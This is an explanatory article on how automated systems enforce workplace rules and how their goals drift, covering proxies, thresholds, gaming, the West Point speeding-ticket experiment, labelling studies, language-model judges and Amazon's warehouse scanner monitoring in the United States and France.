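# AI systems that enforce rules on workers, and how their monitoring goals drift

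## How automated rule enforcement at work is built, and how its goals drift

Employers have long had rules about hours, breaks, safety and manners. For most of industrial history, foremen enforced them by watching workers in person, but software now does much of the monitoring. A warehouse scanner records when a worker last handled an item, a device in a truck's cab logs how long the driver has been at the wheel, and a delivery app compares a courier's selfie with the photo on file. An enforcement system is software that checks people's conduct against a rule and then triggers or recommends a consequence, such as a message on a screen, a lost shift or dismissal. These systems are part of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers.

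Employers used data to manage workers before the practice was called algorithmic management. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, a study for the European Commission, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) point out that call centres already tracked employees' performance with software in the 1990s, and that the scientific management of the early twentieth century used a rudimentary form of data analysis. Then as now, employers could seldom measure exactly what they wanted, so they measured something related, which could diverge from their goal.

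A monitoring system's goals are those of the people who commission it, configure it and act on its output. Those goals can drift a long way without anyone changing the code.

### From aim to appeal

In an invented example, an online clothes shop runs a depot for returned parcels, where workers open each parcel, check the garment for stains and damage, scan its label and hang it on a rail for resale. Returns have begun to pile up in the afternoons, and the depot's manager suspects that some people disappear for half an hour at a time. The shop's aim, meaning the outcome the rule exists to secure, is to have returned clothes back on sale within a day. The manager has already made a choice by focusing on this aim. She might have cared more about fairness to the colleagues who cover for absent workers, or about finding out whether the depot has too few staff in the afternoon, and either concern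 would have led her to a different response.

A supervisor can apply a rule such as "staff must not stop work for long periods without explanation" as written, because he knows who has gone to fetch packing tape and who is asleep in the stockroom. Before a program can apply it, somebody has to decide what counts as stopping, how long a "long period" is, who must explain and to whom, and whether a trip to the toilet needs explaining.

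The depot's scanners already record the time of every scan, so the manager uses minutes since the last scan as the proxy, the measure that the system checks in place of the aim. It costs nothing extra, which is usually why a proxy is chosen. But a worker may still be working between scans, perhaps freeing a jammed conveyor, training a new colleague, or going over a wedding dress with forty buttons. Cameras above the benches would catch some of those cases and misread others, and they would cost more and be much more intrusive.

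The manager then sets the threshold, the value at which the system raises a flag. Suppose she picks fifteen minutes. She must also decide whether to count single gaps or the total over a shift, whether wedding dresses and socks get the same allowance, and how to treat a worker whose bench is furthest from the toilets or who has a medical reason to go often.

A gap of twenty-two minutes then produces a flag. A flag that reads "idle for 22 minutes" claims more than one that reads "no scans from 14:10 to 14:32", because the scanner recorded only the missing scans and nobody has yet established that the worker was idle. The flag could go to the worker first, with a box for a reason, or straight to a supervisor. Since the rule forbids only *unexplained* pauses, a system that never collects explanations enforces a harsher rule than the one on the noticeboard.

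A sanction is the consequence of a flag. A worker might get a conversation after the first flag, a written warning after the third, and dismissal after the sixth. The software can issue sanctions itself or recommend them to a manager. A manager with forty recommendations waiting may well approve them all, so this second design may be less safe than it looks. Human review, in which a person examines a flag before or after the sanction, can range from investigating the case to just clicking a button.

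Last, the worker may appeal. Someone has to decide who hears the appeal, how many days the worker has to file it, which records the worker can see, and whether the warning stands in the meantime. If the worker wins because the conveyor had jammed, someone also has to decide whether to adjust the system so that the next jam does not flag the next worker. These questions are not very technical, but once someone has typed the answers into a settings page, they no longer look like decisions.

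The flag on the worker at the jammed conveyor is a false positive, because that worker did not break the rule. Suppose another worker watches football on his phone and scans one shirt every fourteen minutes. He is breaking the rule, but the system misses him, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to ten minutes would catch him, at least until he noticed, but would also flag more people who were fetching tape. Raising it to thirty would flag fewer people wrongly but miss more real breaches. No threshold removes both errors as long as the proxy does not distinguish a jam from a football match. Where real breaches are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false flags.

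The two errors also affect different people. The football slows the shop's returns, a loss spread thinly over the business, while the false flag puts a mark on the conveyor worker's record and may lose her the job. An error asymmetry is a difference in how often the errors occur, how much harm they do or who is harmed. Here it gives whoever chooses the threshold a standing reason to set it too low, because somebody else bears most of the harm.

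### How the goal moves

The football fan is gaming the system, which means satisfying the proxy without serving the aim. Workers can do this without being lazy or dishonest. The careful inspector who stops inspecting the wedding dress to scan a pair of socks, just to keep the clock from reaching fifteen, is also gaming the system, and her work suffers as a result.

Resistance, unlike gaming, is open or covert action against the monitoring itself. Workers resist when they sign a petition, tape over a camera, take the employer to court or leave the scanner in a locker. When workers resist openly, the employer knows it has a dispute. But when they game a rule, the number of long gaps falls, the dashboard improves, and the manager concludes that the rule is working.

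Goodhart's law describes the general pattern. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In the depot, long gaps between scans may really have gone with skiving while nobody had a reason to think about gaps. After the first written warning everybody has a reason, and the old connection weakens. (Economists have a formal model of the same trouble, in which workers move effort from what the employer cannot measure to what it can.)

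Goodhart's law describes only a tendency. A proxy that workers can hardly satisfy without doing the real job will hold up better than one they can reset with a stray pair of socks. The law is a reason to ask how easily workers can produce each number.

If the pressure lasts, the depot may reach proxy substitution, in which meeting the measured number has replaced pursuing the aim. Managers contribute to this as much as workers do. Suppose head office starts to rank its depots by minutes lost to long gaps. To protect her depot's rank, the manager moves her quickest scanners to the front benches and stops sending people to help with jams. Inspections get shorter, so stained shirts go back on sale and are returned again. Every chart looks good, but the clothes take longer to reach a satisfied buyer than before.

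Scope creep means extending a system's data or powers to conduct or decisions outside its stated aim. The depot installed the gap report to clear a backlog. In November someone uses it to decide who gets overtime before Christmas, in January to draw up a redundancy list, and in March to see which workers were away from their benches at the same time as a union organiser. Each step is easy because the data already exist and using them once more takes almost no effort. Unlike proxy substitution, which can set in without anyone deciding anything, scope creep usually involves a person opening the file for a new purpose, so a rule about who may do that can forbid a specific act.

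Both are forms of goal drift, and one can lead to the other. Once employers use scan gaps to decide who keeps a job, workers have much more reason to game them.

### What AI adds

All the monitoring in the depot relies on counting events, such as scans. Time clocks, keystroke loggers and satellite trackers in vans work in much the same way. Machine-learning models can also sort speech, images and text into categories, such as whether a greeting was friendly, a driver's eyes were closed or an email sounds angry. An employer can therefore automate rules that once needed a supervisor to listen or watch, and can apply them to every conversation instead of the few a supervisor happens to overhear.

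Burger King is a mild example. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported in February that the chain's owner, Restaurant Brands International, was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants. A voice named Patty recites recipes to employees through the headsets and alerts managers when the drinks machine runs low or a customer reports a dirty bathroom. The system can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share the results with managers. According to Deseret News (2026), it listens from when a customer pulls into the drive-through until the interaction ends. The company planned to offer the wider platform, BK Assistant, to all its US restaurants by the end of 2026.

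Burger King aims for hospitality and uses a handful of phrases as a proxy for it. HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports, citing Thibault Roux, the chain's chief digital officer, that the company asked franchisees and customers how to define and measure friendliness, then trained the AI to detect those phrases. Managers can ask the assistant how their restaurant is scoring. The proxy differs from the aim because an employee can say "thank you" in a bored voice, or have a warm exchange with a customer without using any of the phrases.

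Checking for a "please" is still counting, even when the system has to pick the word out of engine noise. Assessing tone takes judgement, and Roux said that the company was working on ways to capture tone. Such a measure might come closer to the aim, but it would be harder to contest. A cashier can dispute a record that she never said "thank you", because she either said it or didn't, and there may be a recording. It is harder to see how she could dispute a low score for warmth if she has a flat voice, a heavy cold or an accent that the model handles badly.

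Burger King denies that it is building a disciplinary tool. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company told Durbin, describing the assistant as a coaching aid and the key words as one signal among many. Kaye, in *Burger King rolls out AI headsets that track employee 'friendliness'*, describes a company video in which "friendliness scores" are assigned to locations. On this account, the process ends with a report to the manager, without a sanction, so the assistant falls short of being an enforcement system, though not by much. If only one person works the drive-through headset on a given shift, the restaurant's score for that shift is that person's score, and a manager can identify them from the rota.

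Some systems elsewhere in the industry have already gone further. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) is a trade-press summary of an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main. It covers technology that Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King use or are testing, which can track anything from delivery drivers' speed to employees' efforts to sell extras. Some of these systems produce individual scores and rankings that can affect scheduling, discipline and job security. QSR Web does not link the scores to a particular chain, so the summary is not evidence that Burger King has broken its promise. Workers complained that the technology can overlook real-world circumstances, the same problem as in the jammed conveyor example.

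### How common the systems are

The best figures for Europe come from AIM-WORK, a survey that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with the Commission's employment department. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the polling firm Ipsos called a random sample of mobile numbers and interviewed 70,316 working-age people across all 27 EU states, with about 1,250 interviews in each of the smallest countries and about 3,750 in each of the largest. The main results cover only employees. They exclude self-employed couriers and drivers, whom Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues describe as often at the forefront of these practices.

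The survey separates digital monitoring from algorithmic management. Digital monitoring is the use of digital tools to collect data systematically about work and workers, with the stated or unstated intent of influencing, managing or evaluating them. Algorithmic management is the use of digital technology, with or without AI, to automate the management and coordination of staff. This definition is narrower than usual because it excludes monitoring. Interviewers asked workers whether automatic systems sometimes did managers' typical tasks with little or no human input. The shares of workers who reported each practice were as follows.

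| Digital monitoring | Share | Algorithmic management | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | Allocates shifts or hours | 24% |
| Entry, exit or movement (e.g. swipe cards) | 36% | Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Cameras | 14% | Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Internet use | 14% | Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
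| Computer use (e.g. keystrokes) | 11% | Can cancel shifts over a low rating | 7% |
| Vehicle location | 8% | Sets the pace of work | 5% |
| Social media | 7% | Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% |
| Location sensors in the workplace | 4% | | |

Most of this is fairly routine, such as clocking in, swiping a card or receiving a rota from an app. The only automatic sanction listed is cancelling shifts when a worker's rating drops too low, which about one worker in fourteen reported. Rates also vary widely between countries. Half of Romanian workers reported monitoring by camera, compared with 5% of German workers, and the share reporting automatic cancelling ranged from 16% in Spain to 1% in Finland.

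Many workers face several practices at once. *The Algorithmic Workplace* (Social Europe, 2025), by three of the survey's four authors, groups workers by the mix they face. About 39% had neither monitoring nor algorithmic management, while 2% worked under every form the researchers distinguish. That 2%, and another 7% who had both their physical location tracked and their work directed automatically, reported more stress and less autonomy. These correlations do not show that the software was the cause.

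Other surveys give very different figures. The OECD questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers and found algorithmic management in 79% of firms across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and in 90% of American firms. A 2022 pilot for AIM-WORK found it among roughly one in five workers in Germany and one in three in Spain. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counted. If a firm uses a tool on a single team, a survey of firms counts the whole firm, while a survey of workers counts only that team. The OECD's definition also included monitoring, so a firm could qualify just by recording working time electronically. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that this definition groups harmless practices with consequential ones.

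Survey results also depend on question wording and method. About a third of workers in the pilot said they used no digital tools at work, compared with only about 8% in AIM-WORK. The researchers attribute most of the change to the question, which now specified the past twelve months. They also warn that online polls tend to overstate the use of digital technology, since the people who answer them are already online. One such poll put regular use of AI at work in Poland at 54%, while the telephone survey found that 28% had used it at all in the past year.

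AIM-WORK may understate how much monitoring goes on, because workers can report only what they have noticed or heard about, while a manager can list the software the firm has bought. Only about half of the workers who reported monitoring said their employer had explicitly told them about it.

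## Two experiments in turning a written rule into an automatic one

Before the scanners flagged anyone, the manager of the returns depot had already determined much of what would happen to her staff. Two experiments, neither of which studied employees, give an idea of how much such early decisions matter. In one, programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits on a single recorded drive. In the other, online workers judged photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, along with comments from internet forums. In both, the researchers kept the conduct the same and varied how people turned the rule into something a machine could apply, so differences in severity came from that step.

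### Fifty-two programs for one drive

A speed limit looks about as easy to automate as a rule can be, because enforcing it means comparing two numbers, and the driver's intentions don't matter. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They gave 52 programmers speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of realistic speed limits for the route. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

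The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets the programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) says the experiment showed that a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, or about one every seven seconds. The trip followed a commuting route where police stationed at most two cars a day and often none. Students in the letter-of-the-law group were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

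The gap arose because a speed limit alone doesn't define how far over it a car must go, or for how long, before it counts as an offence. Ars Technica notes that most American police allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit. It is also unclear whether a driver who stays over the limit for a whole minute has committed one offence or as many as there are readings, and whether dipping below the limit for a moment and then speeding up again counts as a second offence.

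An invented example shows how much the answers matter. A car drives for a minute on a road with a 30 mph limit, and a device records its speed every five seconds: 29, 31, 32, 34, 33, 30, 31, 36, 37, 33, 31, 29. Five programs could process these readings as follows.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 30 | 9 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 30 | 2 |
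| The same, but joining runs less than 15 seconds apart | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 35 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run above 35 that lasts at least ten seconds | 0 |

Any of the five programs could carry the comment "enforces the 30 mph limit" at the top of the file. If the device took a reading every second, the first program would issue about 45 tickets for the same minute of driving, while the other totals would probably stay the same. The more frequent readings would multiply the penalty by five without anyone deciding to be stricter. The depot's fifteen-minute rule has the same flaw, since a 45-minute absence could produce one flag or three.

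Some of the leniency in the gentler programs was arguably a matter of accuracy rather than mercy. On hilly stretches, the Prius went over the speed limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was doing everything possible to comply. The Oxford Uehiro Centre takes this as a reason for a buffer zone.

The experiment has limits. The programmers were students without legal training, nobody had to pay the tickets, and a real agency would presumably notice if its system fined a commuter 500 times in one morning. Part of the variation in results also came from the researchers' instructions, which told some students to be literal and others not to be. Still, the students had little faith in their programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed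 by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a back door exempting herself.

### Who checks the translation

Shay and colleagues recommended that the responsible authority draft a software specification and test the result rigorously. According to Robohub, they also warned against outsourcing the coding, because seemingly minor details turned out to need a decision by someone with the authority to make rules. An employer who buys monitoring software and keeps the default settings also outsources those decisions, perhaps unknowingly.

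A specification helps only if someone can tell whether the code matches it, which can be difficult. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for law, meant for lawyers to read. In a user study, French lawyers took a two-hour crash course and then examined a program that implemented part of the US tax code and contained a bug the researchers had planted. Seven of the lawyers said they could certify that the program did exactly what the law says and nothing more, but only two of them spotted the bug. The researchers found this very encouraging after so little training, and that may be fair, but the other five were ready to approve a faulty program.

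Even correct documentation can leave out the part a person would want to dispute. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that a description of how a program works does not explain why the coder read the law in a particular way. It argues that an unjustified choice of interpretation can make a public authority's automated decision legally arbitrary. In one of its examples, about limits on driving time, a program may be able to assign a permitted period of extra driving to either of two weeks.

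*Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it. A mismatch between a written rule and its software may therefore be intentional rather than a programming error. If it is intentional, it is useful to know who wanted it and whether the people subject to the rule were told.

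### Labelling facts and labelling violations

Machine-learning systems learn categories such as "aggressive-looking dog" or "obscene comment" from examples that people have labelled, because nobody can write a simple formula for them. How severe the system is depends partly on the question those people answered.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of asking people whether something breaks a written rule. They wrote four rules based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule listed three features, any of which would break it. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge every item under each method. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

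Under the first method, people answered three factual questions, such as whether the dog in a picture was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted the item as breaking the rule if any answer was yes. Under the second method, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. One would expect the two methods to agree, since the rules depended only on those features.

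They did not agree. On average the factual method produced more violations under every rule.

| Rule | Features that break it | Extra share of labellers whose answers meant "violation" under the factual method |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
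| Dogs in flats | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. For example, they seemed to judge a dog as slightly smaller when its size decided whether it could live in the building.

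The averages understate how much the two methods differed on harder items, because many items were easy. The methods gave significantly different verdicts on about 38% of the meal pictures, and on about 63% of those where the people answering factual questions disagreed among themselves. For the forum comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people answering factual questions had answered differently because they lacked context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. They told a further group what the judgment was about, for instance whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, before asking the factual questions. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of people judging violations. In checks on a subsample, it also made no difference whether people gave the verdict before or after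 the reasons, or whether the question was about compliance instead of violation.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they think a verdict may hurt someone. Decision theory can make this precise. If a labeller thinks an item breaks the rule with probability *p*, a wrong accusation does harm *A*, and a missed breach does harm *M*, then calling it a violation is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). If the two mistakes seem equally bad, the cut-off is one half. If a wrong accusation seems three times as bad, the cut-off is three quarters, and close calls go in the accused's favour. A labeller who is only describing a dog has no accused person to consider. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiment measured the verdicts and not the reasons behind them.

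Turning factual labels into a verdict can make enforcement harsher. If a labeller wrongly says yes to each of three features 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, an item with none of the features has a 27% chance of at least one wrong yes. A single yes is enough for the item to be judged a violation, however doubtful the labeller was.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on both kinds of label and tested them against the judgments of people who had read the rule. The difference between the labels carried over to the classifiers. Under all four rules, those trained on factual labels were less accurate and produced more false positives, although the accuracy gap for the forum comments was not always statistically significant. The typical loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding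 50 to 95% of the training data.

Whether those extra flags were false depends on whose judgment counts as correct. The study uses the verdict of someone who has read the rule. A safety manager who wants a flag for every missing hard hat might say that the factual labels were right and the lenient humans were wrong, and the researchers call it an open question whether judges should settle the facts first. But there is little doubt about whether a hard hat is missing. The choice of method matters more for vague features such as "aggressive", "well groomed", or the warmth of a greeting, which an employer might want to score.

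Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training commercial systems on factual labels is standard, since these labels are cheap and often already exist, but developers disclose too little to prove it. One of the few examples the researchers found was a system for checking a dress code on a construction site.

### Language models as judges

The classifiers in that study now look dated. An employer no longer needs to collect thousands of labels for each rule, because a language model can apply the written rule directly to a transcript. But someone still has to write the question for the model, and "did the cashier interrupt the customer?" may produce different results from "did the cashier break the courtesy rule?"

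Language models seem to respond to more than a rule's literal wording. People judge whether someone broke a rule by both its text and its purpose. If a sign forbids shoes indoors to keep the carpet clean, a visitor in spotless new slippers may violate the text but not the purpose, while one with muddy bare feet violates only the purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that earlier researchers gave language models cases of this kind and found very high correlations with human verdicts. It also found that a model's repeated answers varied less than those of a comparable group of people.

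The second finding matters for enforcement. Suppose 60 of 100 supervisors would rule against a worker and 40 would rule in the worker's favor. A model that matches people well on average may still give the majority's answer nearly every time. Workers would then get the same treatment whoever was on shift, which is a gain, but a worker with a decent argument would lose the chance of getting one of the 40.

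Consistency across cases also does not guarantee consistency when the rules are presented differently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested language models as judges of 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its AI should behave, so the models were judging the conduct of AI systems rather than people. Each model judged whether a scenario violated a particular rule, seeing either that rule alone or the full set. The researchers collected five judgments for each combination of model, scenario and rule. The models reported a violation less often when they saw the full set.

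Whether a scenario violates one rule should not logically depend on the presence of 56 others, at least when the question is about that rule alone. Judges may miss breaches when given the full set, or find breaches that aren't there when given a single rule, and the pattern doesn't show which. Either way, if the effect carries over to workplace rules, an employer who pastes in the whole staff handbook will get fewer flags than one who checks it rule by rule, though both could truthfully tell their staff that they enforce the same handbook with the same model.

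In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues could still write that automated systems are completely predictable and react to the same input in exactly the same way every time. An outsider can read a speed-ticket program's code and find the line that sets the tolerance, but a language model's leniency may depend on how much other text surrounds the rule, and no line of code records that leniency.

### Letter and discretion

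The arguments for enforcing rules to the letter are predictability and equal treatment. People can plan around a fixed rule, and an official without discretion cannot use it to favour friends. *When logic lays down the law* (2018), which considers making the algorithm itself the law, grants that this would remove ambiguity and could save money now spent on courses on interpreting the law.

Strong evidence on equal treatment comes from real roads. Researchers used speed and location data from the ride-hailing company Lyft to observe how people drove before any officer became involved. They found that police were more likely to ticket drivers from racial minorities than white drivers who behaved similarly, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable rates of accidents and reoffending, so a difference in risk does not explain the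 difference in treatment. *Man vs. Machine* compared tickets written by police officers in Lafayette, Louisiana, with tickets from automated cameras, which it used to estimate who was actually speeding.

Cameras do not guarantee an equal burden, however. The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists* describes a programme that monitors drivers at nearly 300 locations. A camera may treat identical readings the same way, but officials still choose where to put it and what reading results in a ticket. Under Mayor Lori Lightfoot, Chicago expanded its ticketing mainly by lowering the speed threshold, not by adding cameras.

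One argument for discretion is that legislators probably never expected total enforcement. Hartzog and colleagues argue that many laws were implicitly written with leniency in mind, because catching people used to take time and money. A fine that seems reasonable for a driver caught once a year becomes absurd if the driver is fined 500 times an hour. They add that designers of an automated system must decide in advance how it will respond to every situation, but cannot foresee them all. For example, a driver may be speeding to get someone to hospital, or a robotic car may slide through a stop sign on snow and record a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning.

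Their remedy is to keep some inefficiency on purpose. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and say that whoever automates one of these should keep humans involved in the others. They support this more with argument and examples than with measurement. The labelling experiment gives some support, since it shows that ordinary people judging a violation are more lenient than a mechanical combination of facts would be. It does not show that the leniency goes to those who deserve it, and the Lyft data give reason to worry that it might not.

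Literal enforcement also changes what an accused person can argue. *When logic lays down the law* observes that if the algorithm is the law, any plea against how the law is applied can only be a plea against the law itself. The worker with the jammed conveyor could no longer say that the fifteen-minute rule was never meant for her case, and would have to get the rule changed.

The two positions can be partly reconciled, because much leniency can be written down. A 5 mph tolerance or a ten-second minimum, published in advance, applies to every driver, whereas an officer can extend an unwritten tolerance to some drivers and withhold it from others. A person's judgment is hardest to replace in the cases nobody thought to list. When Hartzog and Conti presented the speeding experiment, an audience member raised YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which often remove legitimate videos. According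 to Robohub, the session's moderator, Harry Surden, concluded that appealing should be just as easy as the takedown.

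## Scanner monitoring in Amazon warehouses

Amazon runs its warehouses on a much larger version of the returns depot's system. In a fulfilment centre, Amazon's term for a warehouse that stores and dispatches goods, almost everything a worker touches has a barcode, including the items, shelves, totes and the worker's badge. A worker starts a shift by scanning the badge, and every later scan adds a time and a place to that person's record. Someone who stows goods scans each item, then scans the spot where it will go and puts it there. Amazon needs these records to find its stock, but they also show how long each worker took between one item and the next.

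*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes the system as workers in the United States know it. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon workers, and she interviewed 16 workers at 16 warehouses in 12 states. They had been packers, stowers or pickers for six months to five years, most were in their twenties, and none was a manager. Cheon found them through forums where people ask for help and complain, and many people she approached turned her down, often because they thought she worked for Amazon. The study is therefore better evidence of how the tracking works than of how many workers hold a given opinion of it.

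The most important number for these workers is their rate, the number of items they process per hour. People in the forums said that a new picker, who fetches items from the shelves, had to pick a little over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. That is about one item every 18 seconds, or every 8.6 seconds at peak. Monitors at the workstations show workers their own performance, an app sends them notices about it, and managers can follow each person live on a laptop. Workers who don't "make rate" may be disciplined or dismissed.

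As in the depot, the software also counts the gaps between scans. In the United States, Amazon calls them "time off task", or TOT. In France, its dispute with the data regulator was about "idle time" and, for shorter gaps, "latency".

### Work without barcodes

Amazon distinguishes direct tasks (receiving, stowing, picking and packing) from indirect ones, such as restocking a station, clearing empty totes or showing a new colleague what to do. Direct tasks generate scans as a by-product, but indirect tasks don't.

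A worker who trains others told Cheon that "as far as the computer can tell" she is doing nothing, so she has to enter a labour code by hand to explain the lack of scans. Another worker noticed that managers no longer scanned her badge after she moved from picking to carrying totes. When she asked why, her manager said they entered the work manually.

The time-off-task figure therefore depends on somebody remembering to type in a code. The worker at the jammed conveyor in the depot had no way to tell the system what she was doing. Amazon's trainer can do so, but this makes her responsible for preventing the false positive. If she or her manager forgets to enter the code, the system will presumably record her morning of teaching as time off task.

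Cheon and Erickson found that some workers did not hear about the tracking on their first day. One discovered it in the first week, when a manager mentioned the worker's rate, and wondered how anybody could know it. Others searched the forums or Google instead of asking a manager. Workers who don't know about the clock have no reason to game it or to enter the code.

### From a gap to a dismissal in the United States

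In June 2022, the news site Motherboard described documents that Amazon had given to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over workers' right to organise. The documents set out how gaps in scanning led to sanctions at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse. A worker who built up 30 minutes of time off task in a day could get a written warning. Amazon could dismiss a worker who built up two hours in one day, or 30 minutes on each of three days within a year.

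Someone on four ten-hour shifts a week works about 2,000 hours a year. An hour and a half off task, less than a thousandth of that time, could get the worker fired if it fell on three days, but would trigger nothing if it were spread over eighteen days at five minutes a day. As with the speeding programs, much of the severity comes from how the rule groups events.

In June 2021, before Motherboard published, Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period. It said the measure was mainly for finding problems with tools and only secondarily for identifying underperforming workers. Averaging should protect a worker who has one bad day, but it does less for someone whose gaps recur for a good reason, such as a medical condition or a faulty conveyor.

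The best-known dismissal figures cover the rate and productivity in general, and do not separate out time off task. A lawyer for Amazon told the labour board, in a letter The Verge published in April 2019, that the company had dismissed hundreds of people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon told The Verge that the number was about 300 full-time workers, at a site that then employed about 2,500. That is 12%, but the true share was lower because more than 2,500 people must have worked there over those thirteen months. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wrote in his April 2021 letter to shareholders that Amazon dismissed fewer than 2.6% of employees for being unable to do their jobs. Both figures could be right, since one covers a single warehouse and the other covers the whole company in a different period.

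The lawyer also wrote in the letter that the system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity and quality without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. By that account, a worker the system had marked for dismissal would keep the job only if a supervisor stepped in.

Several states have since passed laws on warehouse quotas. California's law, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what may happen if they miss them. It forbids quotas that leave no time for meals, rest or the toilet, and it bars employers from disciplining workers over an undisclosed quota. New York's similar law took effect in 2023. Employers may still measure speed and gaps between scans under these laws, but workers have grounds to dispute the threshold.

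In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas, and that it judged individuals over a long period against the whole site's performance. The commissioner answered that such a peer-to-peer system was just what the law was meant to prevent.

A threshold that depends on colleagues' speed is harder for a worker to use than a fixed one. If a warehouse flags its slowest 5% of workers, someone is always flagged, however fast everyone works. A worker who keeps the same pace can fall below the threshold when others speed up. The employer can truthfully say that it never set a number, though people in Cheon's forums described the rate as a number they had to hit.

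### Three indicators in France

In November 2019, after press reports about working conditions, officials from CNIL, the French data protection authority, visited two Amazon warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. In December 2023 CNIL fined the company's French logistics subsidiary 32 million euros for a monitoring system that CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) calls excessively intrusive. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported the company's appeal the following March, and the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled on 23 December 2025.

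CNIL based its decision on two rules of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. First, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Amazon relied on legitimate interest, which covers processing that a company needs for a genuine purpose, unless the harm to people's rights and interests outweighs that purpose. Second, under the data minimisation rule, a company with a valid basis may still process only the data its purpose requires. CNIL accepted that Amazon had good reasons to track parcels closely, but disputed how closely it had to track the people handling them, and found that three indicators had no legal basis.

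The first indicator, which Amazon called "Stow Machine Gun", registered an error when someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon says it wanted workers to take enough time to inspect each parcel and to keep a good posture when reaching or twisting. Sustaining that speed would mean scanning 2,880 items an hour, nearly seven times the peak rate for pickers, so the indicator could only catch short bursts. Workers worried about their rate might produce such a burst by scanning a handful of items together and shelving them afterwards. Amazon did not describe it this way, but the indicator may have worked partly as a check on gaming that its other measures encouraged.

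CNIL objected that the indicator let Amazon track every act of storage to the second and attach an error to it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the full decision, CNIL thought that workers could expect some monitoring, but not at that level of precision. The Council of State disagreed. The marketing-news site PPC Land reports that the court found the indicator applied to only one of the four direct tasks, served to find handling and storage errors, and put no pressure on workers' speed. The court has a fair argument on the last point, since a rule against scanning too quickly is unlikely to make anyone work faster.

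The idle-time indicator appeared as a blue bar on supervisors' dashboards after a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes during a direct task. Amazon told CNIL that such gaps typically had one of three causes: a technical fault, a worker who had not mastered the task, or excessive unauthorised breaks. The bar looked the same for all three, although each calls for a different response. A supervisor can find out the cause by asking the worker at the time, but may have to guess when reading the bars at the end of the week.

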